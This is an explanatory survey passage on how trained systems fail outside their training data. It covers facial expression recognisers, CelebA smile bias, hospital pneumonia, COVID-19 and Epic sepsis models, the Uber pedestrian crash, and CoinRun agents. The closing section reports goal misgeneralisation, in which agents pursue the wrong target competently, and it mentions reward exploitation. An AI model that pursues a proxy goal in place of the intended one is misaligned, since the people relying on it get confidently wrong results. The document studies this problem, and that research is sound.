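Suresh, Yeo and Ong (2021) made the broadest comparison, in *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*. They used twelve collections, six of people posing in a laboratory and six of pictures from films, online videos and the web. They trained the same type of network on each collection and tested each network on all twelve. Average accuracy was 76.4% on held-out pictures from the training collection and 42.0% on the other collections, where guessing would give 14.3%. Training on eleven collections and testing on the twelfth gave 65.6%.

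A tenfold increase in training pictures was associated with a gain of about 10 percentage points on unfamiliar collections. The number of training pictures could even matter more than their source. On SFEW, a set of film stills, a network trained on SFEW's own 743 training pictures scored 45.7%, while one trained on about 227,000 web pictures from the AffectNet collection scored 53.0%.

Newer systems show the same weakness. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) trained three leading recognisers on three web collections. The best, POSTER++, scored 92% on the RAF-DB collection after training on it, but 75% after training on AffectNet. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a review of 167 studies, gives similar figures for one method, 92.21% and 76.16%. Another recogniser, DAN, scored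 76% on RAF-DB after training on it, but 37% on the ExpW collection.

ExpW's greater difficulty explains part of that 39-point drop. DAN scored only 60% on ExpW even when trained on it, so training on a different collection accounts for 23 points of the drop. An easier collection can also hide the loss from unfamiliarity. After training on AffectNet, POSTER++ scored 67% on AffectNet's held-out pictures and 75% on the unfamiliar RAF-DB.

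*Generalizable Facial Expression Recognition* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports enough results to make the fairer comparison on five collections. Each row below gives the accuracy of three classifiers on the same test pictures. EAC is a leading method from 2022, and CAFE is Zhang and colleagues' own.

| Test pictures | EAC trained on this collection | EAC trained on RAF-DB | CAFE trained on RAF-DB |
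|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 89.5% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| FERPlus | 89.0% | 54.4% | 73.2% |
| MMA | 65.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| SFEW | 52.5% | 43.4% | 52.9% |
| AffectNet | 64.8% | 43.9% | 45.9% |

EAC scored 9 to 35 points lower when trained on RAF-DB than when trained on the dataset it was tested on. The held-out score is also a poor guide to which method to choose. EAC beat an older method, SCN, by about two points on RAF-DB's held-out images, but SCN was four points better on FERPlus.

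### Happiness compared with other expressions

Recognition of happiness probably worsens less on unfamiliar faces than recognition of other expressions. Jamróz and colleagues found that recognisers were more accurate on happy faces than on fear, sadness or disgust, and they describe happiness as the easiest expression for people too. The recognisers often confused surprise with fear, a kind of mistake that lowers a seven-class score but doesn't affect a smile detector. Every error in separating happy faces from the rest is also a seven-class error, so accuracy on the simpler task can't be lower. After training on AffectNet, POSTER++ must therefore have separated happy faces from others on RAF-DB at least 75% of the time, and probably much more often.

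Some of this advantage may come from how common happy faces are in the training data. They make up 47% of the AffectNet training pictures that Suresh and colleagues used, while disgust makes up 1.3%. A recogniser trained on that mix will tend to choose "happy" when the evidence is weak, so it finds more happy faces but also mislabels more of the others as happy. A high detection rate for happy faces is therefore no evidence that a recogniser would reject a smiley icon, because accepting the icon would be another false "happy" label.

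### Different labels for the same face

A recogniser that has learned no spurious features can still lose accuracy on a new collection, because the people who labelled the two collections may disagree about the same face. This is concept shift, as described in the first section. Georgiou and colleagues report that AffectNet's annotators agreed on only 60.7% of the pictures that two of them labelled. A recogniser that copied one annotator perfectly would therefore score about 61% against the other on those pictures. Recognisers trained on AffectNet score around 65% on its test set, so much of their remaining error may come from disagreement between annotators.

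The table above helps separate the two causes. EAC and CAFE learned from the same RAF-DB labels, and the researchers scored them against the same test labels, so any difference in labelling habits affects both. CAFE still scored 19 points higher on FERPlus and 20 points higher on MMA, so those gains must come mainly from the features the classifiers used. On AffectNet, CAFE gained only 2 points and stayed 19 points behind the classifier trained on AffectNet. Zhang and colleagues blame AffectNet's noisy labels, which would explain why better features hardly helped. CAFE's features may also be worse suited to AffectNet's pictures.

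CAFE starts from the features that CLIP computes for a face and leaves CLIP unchanged. A second network learns only how much of each feature to keep, by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained a classifier on CLIP's features alongside those of an ordinary trainable network, accuracy on MMA was 44.6%, compared with 56.8% for CAFE. This is probably because the ordinary network could still learn features specific to RAF-DB, and the classifier used them.

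*A Deep Learning Perspective on the Origin of Facial Expressions* (2017), an older paper, reports very high scores across collections and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that features learned from one collection can be applied "almost directly" to another. These features resembled the Facial Action Coding System, a standard catalogue of facial muscle movements. The paper's general method was to keep a trained network's features and replace or adjust its output layers for each new task. Its conclusion therefore fits the Waterbirds experiments, in which networks had often learned the right feature but gave it too little weight.

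To measure directly how much each cause contributes, researchers would need the same annotators to label pictures from both collections. Any remaining drop in accuracy would then come from differences in the pictures.

### Gender in a smile detector

CelebA, the set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with sex, also has a "Smiling" label. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) points out that the "Male" label records how annotators classified each person's appearance, not how the person identifies. In the test set, 6,892 of the 12,246 women (56%) have the smiling label, compared with 3,094 of the 7,714 men (40%), according to *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (2020). A rule that labels every woman as smiling and every man as not smiling would be right 58% of the time without using the mouth.

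Ordinary training favors using that correlation because it lowers a classifier's average error. Suppose a mouth gives no evidence either way about whether the person is smiling. The classifier with the lowest average error would estimate the chance of a smile at 56% for a woman and 40% for a man. With a cut-off of 50%, it would label the same mouth as smiling on a woman and not smiling on a man. Clear smiles would get the same label on both, so the average score would hardly reveal the difference. In a setting where men smile as often as women, using the correlation would cause the classifier to miss more men's smiles.

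*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes a smile classifier trained on a subset of CelebA that strengthened this correlation, with more of the women smiling and fewer of the men. The researchers' measure of reliance on such an attribute was highest, on average, for smiling women and lowest for smiling men. This supports the explanation above, but the researchers chose the strength of the correlation.

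Methods for reducing bias may have little effect on accuracy with the original CelebA mix. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* compared several of these methods, and accuracy on smiling faces stayed between 91.6% and 92.2% with all of them. The paper suggests that the methods are better suited to data with more uneven groups.

A more direct test changes one attribute of a face and measures how the smile score changes. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) did this for a classifier trained on CelebA. A generator network turns a list of numbers into a realistic face, and the researchers found directions in that list that correspond to attributes such as hair or make-up. They moved a face along one direction at a time, and the smile score changed roughly in proportion to the distance. Many of the attributes are correlated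 in CelebA, so a step meant to change one may also change others, possibly including the smile.

It can also be hard to decide whether an attribute is spurious. *Mitigating Bias in Visual Transformers via Targeted Alignment* (2023) found that a CelebA classifier missed more smiles on faces without the label "High Cheekbones", and treated this as a bias. But a broad smile raises the cheeks, so annotators may have given that label partly because the person was smiling. The smiles on faces without the label may simply be fainter.

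### Cartoon and monkey faces

In *Multi-Domain Norm-Referenced Encoding Enables Data Efficient Transfer Learning of Facial Expression Recognition*, Stettler, Lappe and colleagues (2023) tested how well recognisers trained on photographs of people handle other kinds of face. They made computer-generated heads of five humans, five monkeys and five cartoon characters, each with the same seven expressions. They used the same movements of the underlying 3D model to produce each expression on every head, so a monkey's smile matched a human's in shape. Four networks trained on AffectNet photographs classified between 33.8% and 63.1% of these pictures correctly, compared with 14.3% expected from guessing.

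The researchers then added weaker versions of each expression and reported separate results for each kind of head for CORnet-S, the best of the four networks. It scored 62.5% on humans, 44% on monkeys and 32% on cartoons. These figures are rough because the test had only 75 pictures. Even the human heads were computer graphics, unlike the photographs in AffectNet.

Stettler and colleagues' own method is based on a theory of how the brain represents faces. It describes an expression by its difference from a neutral face of the same kind:

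d = s − r

Here s holds the positions of landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the mouth, and r holds their positions on a neutral face with the same type of head. For each expression, the system has learned the direction in which each landmark moves. It measures how far the landmarks in d have moved in those directions, adds up the results, and chooses the expression with the largest total. A smile raises the corners of the mouth on both human and cartoon faces, even though the mouth may start in a different place.

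After training on nine pictures, this system classified all the full-strength expressions correctly. When weaker expressions were included, it scored 92% on humans, 68% on monkeys and 76% on cartoons. The test suited the method unusually well because the researchers had built the heads so that the landmarks moved in the same way on each. The system also needed a neutral example of every type of head, so someone had to know in advance which types of face it would have to classify.

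A separate set of cartoon characters gave less clear-cut results. With twelve training pictures, the system scored 92.2%, compared with 89% for an earlier network trained on more than 43,000. But the researchers had chosen those twelve by searching the labelled training set for the examples that worked best. When they used the first picture of each expression instead, accuracy was 73.1%.

Two other experiments went beyond photographs of human faces. Kumar and Raman (2020), in *Domain Adaptation based Technique for Image Emotion Recognition*, took an expression recogniser that scored 70.02% on photographs of faces and tested it on general Flickr pictures labelled by emotion, some of which showed no face. It scored 37.18%, and retraining on 8,000 such pictures raised this to 63.87%. *Masked Linear Regression for Learning Local Receptive Fields for Facial Expression Synthesis* (2020) concerns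 programs that add a smile to a picture. Several large generator networks trained on photographs mostly failed on pencil sketches and an animal face, but a much simpler method, in which each output pixel depends on a small patch of the input, worked fairly well. The simpler method's inductive bias suited this task better, though adding a smile is a different problem from recognising one.

### The missing test on icons

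A search of research preprints finds no experiment in which someone trained a smile classifier only on photographs of people and then tested it on emoji or smiley icons. The cartoon heads above come closest, but they have eyes, cheeks and shading that an icon lacks. The experiment would need few resources and could settle the label question for particular classifiers.

The researchers would first need to check the training photographs for smileys, because a portrait collection may contain them on T-shirts, badges or posters. They should train some networks from scratch and start others from a network already trained on varied pictures, since earlier training may change which rule is easiest to learn. They should also repeat each training run several times, because the tumour classifiers in the previous section had almost the same accuracy at familiar hospitals but differed widely at a new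 one.

The test set needs frowning icons as well as smiling ones, because only the two together can distinguish the four rules in the theory section. If a classifier labels the smiling icons "smile" and the frowning ones "not a smile", it is following the curve rule. If it rejects both, it may have learned to require a face, or it may reject anything unfamiliar. Pictures that change gradually from a photograph into an icon would help distinguish these two explanations, because they would show where the classifier stops responding to the smile.

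A complete product may behave differently from the classifier inside it, because many products first run a face detector and pass only the faces it finds to the classifier. When Suresh and colleagues tested three commercial services, Face++ found no face in 67.9% of the test pictures from one collection. A face detector might also reject an icon, so researchers should test the classifier both with and without the detector. If a classifier rejected all of 300 varied icons, its true acceptance rate for icons from that source would probably be below 1%, by the 3/n rule. This result would not apply to masks, dolls or anything else the test did not include.

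### Models trained on pictures and text from the web

CLIP and its successors are a different case, because their training data contains drawings and icons along with the words people use for them. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reports that some individual units inside CLIP respond to the same emotion in photographs, drawings and written words. A unit for happiness responds to both smiling faces and the word "joy". CLIP had therefore learned a feature shared by smiling people and pictures of smiles, without anyone labelling the two as alike.

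More recent models combine a picture network with a language model so users can ask questions about an image. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) studied patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotions. When the researchers used the happiness pattern to rank a set of pictures, 84% to 92% of the top fifty were labeled "happiness", depending on the model. Happiness and sadness gave the best results of the emotions tested. The researchers also found that a pattern can pick out clear examples of an emotion and still classify a whole dataset poorly.

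What such a model outputs for an icon depends on the texts the user offers as choices, as well as on any pattern for happiness in the model. CLIP converts its scores for these texts into probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose a smiley scores 2 for "a smiling person" and 0 for "a frowning person". The model then gives "a smiling person" a probability of 88%. If the user adds "a smiley icon" to the list and it scores 5, the probability of "a smiling person" falls to about 5%, even though the picture and the model are the same.

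Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, measured how much the form of the question matters for faces. They used 2,500 computer-generated portraits, and four psychology experts rated each one for the strength of 40 emotions. Their measure of agreement is 0 at chance and 1 when two sets of ratings are identical. On the five emotions where the experts agreed most, led by elation and amusement, the agreement between two experts was 0.468.

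The published conclusion from that benchmark was that, on average, vision-language models do not reliably do better than random guessing. One of the benchmark's prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model had to add emotions that were not there. The agreement between Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the experts was −0.001 with that prompt and 0.432 with another that included worked examples and set no fixed number of emotions.

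Hallmen and colleagues then tested eleven other models in two ways. When the models wrote out a list of ratings, average agreement was 0.425. When the researchers asked a separate yes/no question for each emotion and used the probability of "yes" as the rating, average agreement was 0.553, higher than the agreement between two experts. About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the rest from using the probability instead of the written answer.

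Most of that improvement depends on a step that converts the probabilities to the experts' rating scale; without it, the gain shrinks from 0.128 to 0.021. Three of the models gave almost no probability to either "yes" or "no" unless the researchers started the answer with the word "Answer". On real photographs of people posing six expressions, asking yes/no questions raised average accuracy by only 3 points, and it lowered accuracy for two models.

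None of these pictures were icons, but the choice of question probably matters even more for icons than for portraits. For a portrait, "Does this face express happiness?" and "Is there a happy person in this picture?" have almost the same answer. For a smiley, "yes" is a reasonable answer to the first question, but the correct answer to the second is "no". A test of these models on icons would therefore have to include both questions, and a developer who wants to measure human happiness would need to use the second.

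## Failures observed in systems put to use

Medicine has the best public record of how trained systems perform outside their training data, because medical researchers sometimes test a system on patients whose data its developers never had and publish the results. The pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors described here were research models that no hospital relied on, but the Epic sepsis model was already running at hundreds of US hospitals when outsiders tested its performance.

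Most of these studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the score at which the system raises an alarm.

### A pneumonia detector that could tell hospitals apart

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai together. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

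Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from NIH, the two training sources. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the held-out test. This is because, when each patient with pneumonia is paired with each patient without it, almost three quarters of the pairs have the pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. The network scored 0.931 on the pooled held-out X-rays, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on NIH's when the researchers scored each hospital separately. The lower scores were a warning, because knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within it.

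The researchers trained a second network to identify where an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Technicians put a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and hospitals use different tokens, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

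The pneumonia network might still not have used this information. To find out, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, held-out test from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
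| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the held-out test, but its scores on the Indiana X-rays did not improve. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, by the same reasoning as when the matching rate was varied in Waterbirds. The Indiana scores may have fallen, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each score could be off by about 0.09 in either direction.

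Pooling the hospitals clearly inflated the held-out score, but it did not necessarily make the detector worse. At Indiana, the pooled network scored 0.815, while networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored 0.725 and 0.756, though the margins of error overlap. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the pooled network wrongly flagged 29% of the other patients in the held-out test and 77% of them at Indiana. Its overall accuracy at that setting was 73% in the held-out test and 24% at Indiana.

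Some of the gap may have other causes. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for people too ill to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's X-rays were also labeled more loosely, as positive for pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

Zech and colleagues had no product to withdraw, but they recommended testing such systems at a varied set of hospitals before anyone relies on them. Building a detector for a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network always distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with light and dark reversed. The researchers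 noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

### COVID-19 detectors and the marks around the lungs

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so many groups took their positive examples from one collection and their negative examples from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors this way. Their 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. As with the portraits and the smiley icon, the training set contained no exceptions to the shortcut.

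The detectors did well on held-out X-rays from the same two collections, which had the same differences. They lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues then examined which image features the detectors used. Saliency maps often highlighted the left/right markers, the image edges and the heart's outline, as well as the lungs. They also trained a generator network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as real disease would, but it also added and removed markers and changed the image borders.

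Editing the X-rays by hand gave the most direct evidence. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the detector's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. When they instead swapped random patches of the same size, none of the 1,000 swaps lowered the positive X-ray's odds as much, and only four raised the negative X-ray's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, raised the odds by a factor of about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show how much such edits can change the output but not their average effect.

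The researchers also checked two rival explanations. Simpler models lost just as much accuracy in Spain, so the network's size did not cause the drop. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs, which would have made the task different.

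Even detectors trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same regional hospital system, did well on their own held-out test and badly on the other dataset. A shortcut can also work at a new hospital. Patients' positions differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both datasets, so a detector that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of disease. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A detector that relies on the tube could pass a test at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

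Later work focused on checking the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each look for one kind of shortcut. They found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection compiled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish positives from one of those three, but they paired them with negatives from a different collection, and a check for sharpness and contrast would not detect a difference in markers. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers free software that screens X-ray collections before training. It names shortcut learning as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found no imaging model fit for clinical use.

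### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells the record-keeping software that many US hospitals use, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every few minutes. The model is a form of logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural network. Epic trained it on records from three health care organisations, which did not include the University of Michigan's hospital.

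Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63. With alerts set to a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis (67%) and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

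Even many of the correct alerts gave doctors little new information. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in time. That is one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. Sixty percent of the patients the model missed received timely antibiotics anyway, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

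Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, explained the discrepancy in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute. He attributed it to the labels rather than to a faulty calculation. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Clinicians had therefore already recognised the sepsis cases used in training. Epic's own tests used the same definition, so they could not measure how the model would do on cases that clinicians had yet to recognise.

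The model's inputs included antibiotics, which made this worse. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the model gained from staff actions. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
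|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Epic's model did no better than chance when a warning would have been most useful. Some of this decline would affect any model, because less is known about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Between the last two conditions, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15.

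The change of hospital may explain less of the failure than it first appears to. The AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.47 even though the hospital, the patients and the definition of sepsis stayed the same. An antibiotic order is a spurious feature for a warning system because it is unavailable in the cases where the warning matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model, and differences in method must account for part of that range.

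The arrival of COVID-19 gives a clearer example of a change in patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital's first case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but the number of sepsis alerts per day rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain the higher share, but not the higher number of alerts, because having fewer healthy patients does not by itself add alerts. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct.

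### Where performance held

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, and it addresses criticisms of the first version's inputs and labels. Each hospital can also adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86.

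| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Here the new model's results largely matched the range Epic had reported, with Michigan just below it and two health systems above it. The AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before staff ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so the new model does not depend on such orders as the old one did. The original model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, so it too had worked tolerably well at some hospitals.

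The table also shows that much still varies between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The study excluded the patients in the last column, who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the score in that period. It also counted only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so a sepsis case that nobody treated would not appear as a miss. According to Epic's figures, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

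Other sepsis systems have also performed well on data from outside their developers' own. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, reports that a model called Sepsis Watch performed strongly across several health systems, but that such results are uncommon. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, describes TREWS, a warning system from Johns Hopkins that nurses and intensive-care doctors helped to design. In a prospective study at several sites, its use was associated with fewer deaths and earlier antibiotics. Mirugwe attributes much of this success to the clinicians' involvement, but TREWS also differed from Epic's model in its training data and its definition of sepsis.

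The variety of the training data may matter too. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) describes models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury that its authors had tested in live use at different hospitals. They found that the models generalised better when trained on data from more varied patients, though they were assessing their own work.

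### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

Official accident investigations are the nearest equivalent outside medicine. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software had done.

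The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the designers had not planned for people who do that. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. When it finally detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless stops.

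None of this would have shown on roads where people crossed at crosswalks. But the Board traced the failure to engineers' decisions, and its account does not establish that the classifier had learned a shortcut from its training examples. The Board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and removed the braking delay.

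### How often, and for what reason

The Epic and Uber cases show that systems in real use can fail on inputs their developers had not allowed for, and that people can be harmed. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because researchers tend to test systems they already suspect, accident investigators start from accidents, and a hospital that finds its software works as promised has little reason to publish.

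Product recalls come closer to a count of failures. Mirugwe cites a study of the 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, had been recalled, most often for diagnostic errors, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures could overstate or understate failures from distribution shift, because a recall can have other causes and happens only if somebody notices the problem.

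*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) cites a review that rated almost all of 232 COVID-19 prediction models at high or unclear risk of bias. That rating is a reason to distrust the models' published accuracy, but it does not mean each one would fail on new patients.

The damage can also be modest. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the newer patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in the earlier period, a difference a ward might not notice.

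Finding the cause of a drop in performance is harder. Mirugwe reports that a program for detecting diabetic eye disease caught 87% of cases in validation, but 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India. In the worst setting there, it correctly cleared only 14% of healthy patients. Mirugwe attributes part of the gap to the clinics photographing eyes without first widening the pupils, which gives poorer images, but the patients were also different. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) notes that the definition of a case, the frequency of the disease and the quality of the records all affect a sepsis model's score, so two hospitals can get different results from a model that works equally well in both.

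Koh and colleagues trained second versions of their classifiers for comparison, but hospitals can rarely train a second version of a commercial product on their own patients. The 2026 validation of Epic's revised model came close to such a comparison, but all four health systems had adjusted the model before switching it on. None of them ran the unadjusted version alongside it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked at these sites.

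## Experiments on agents and language models

A sepsis model outputs a score, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do about it. In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts on what it has learned. It takes an action, receives a new observation that depends partly on that action, and then acts again. An agent that has learned a shortcut rule can carry out a long series of competent actions that lead to the wrong result.

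### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether agents can handle levels they did not train on. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and training makes the ones that led to a reward more likely. The only reward is for taking the coin.

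In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 game levels, each with a coin at the far right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in all of these levels, so the researchers tested which rule the agent had learned by moving the coin to a random place within reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. A held-out test on new levels from the same generator could not have revealed this, because the coin is at the far right in those levels too.

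An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often this happens on 50,000 test levels. The trained agent took the coin in 59.13% of them, and a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random took it in 55.50%. The difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin in plain view behind it.

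A few exceptions in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues' networks learned the harder feature once one example in a hundred was an exception. But in a maze game where the target was cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area near the corner.

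Armstrong and colleagues also tested a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. It compared pictures from 50 of the changed levels with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for the coin. After a person chose the coin reward, the retrained agent took the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm received no rewards from the changed levels, but it needed pictures of them, which developers have only if they know what change to expect.

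### Losing a skill and keeping it for the wrong target

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail on new inputs. It can lose its skill and, for example, run into obstacles or get stuck. In slides on the same work, they illustrate this by changing the contrast of the picture the agent receives. The agent can instead keep its skill but use it to reach the wrong target, which they call goal misgeneralisation. They argue that this second failure is potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can bring about bad situations that an incompetent one would never reach. The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, so goal misgeneralisation is a different problem from a system exploiting a flaw in its reward.

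To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. Under one, the agent is heading for some target. Under the other, it follows fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low but the first explanation gives the path a higher probability:

p(path | heading for some target) > p(path | fixed reactions)

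On a small grid, this test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

"Goal" here is a summary of behaviour, and it can be hard to say exactly what the goal is. The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so reaching the wall was not the actor's goal. The actor and critic had learned different rules, and neither rule involved coins.

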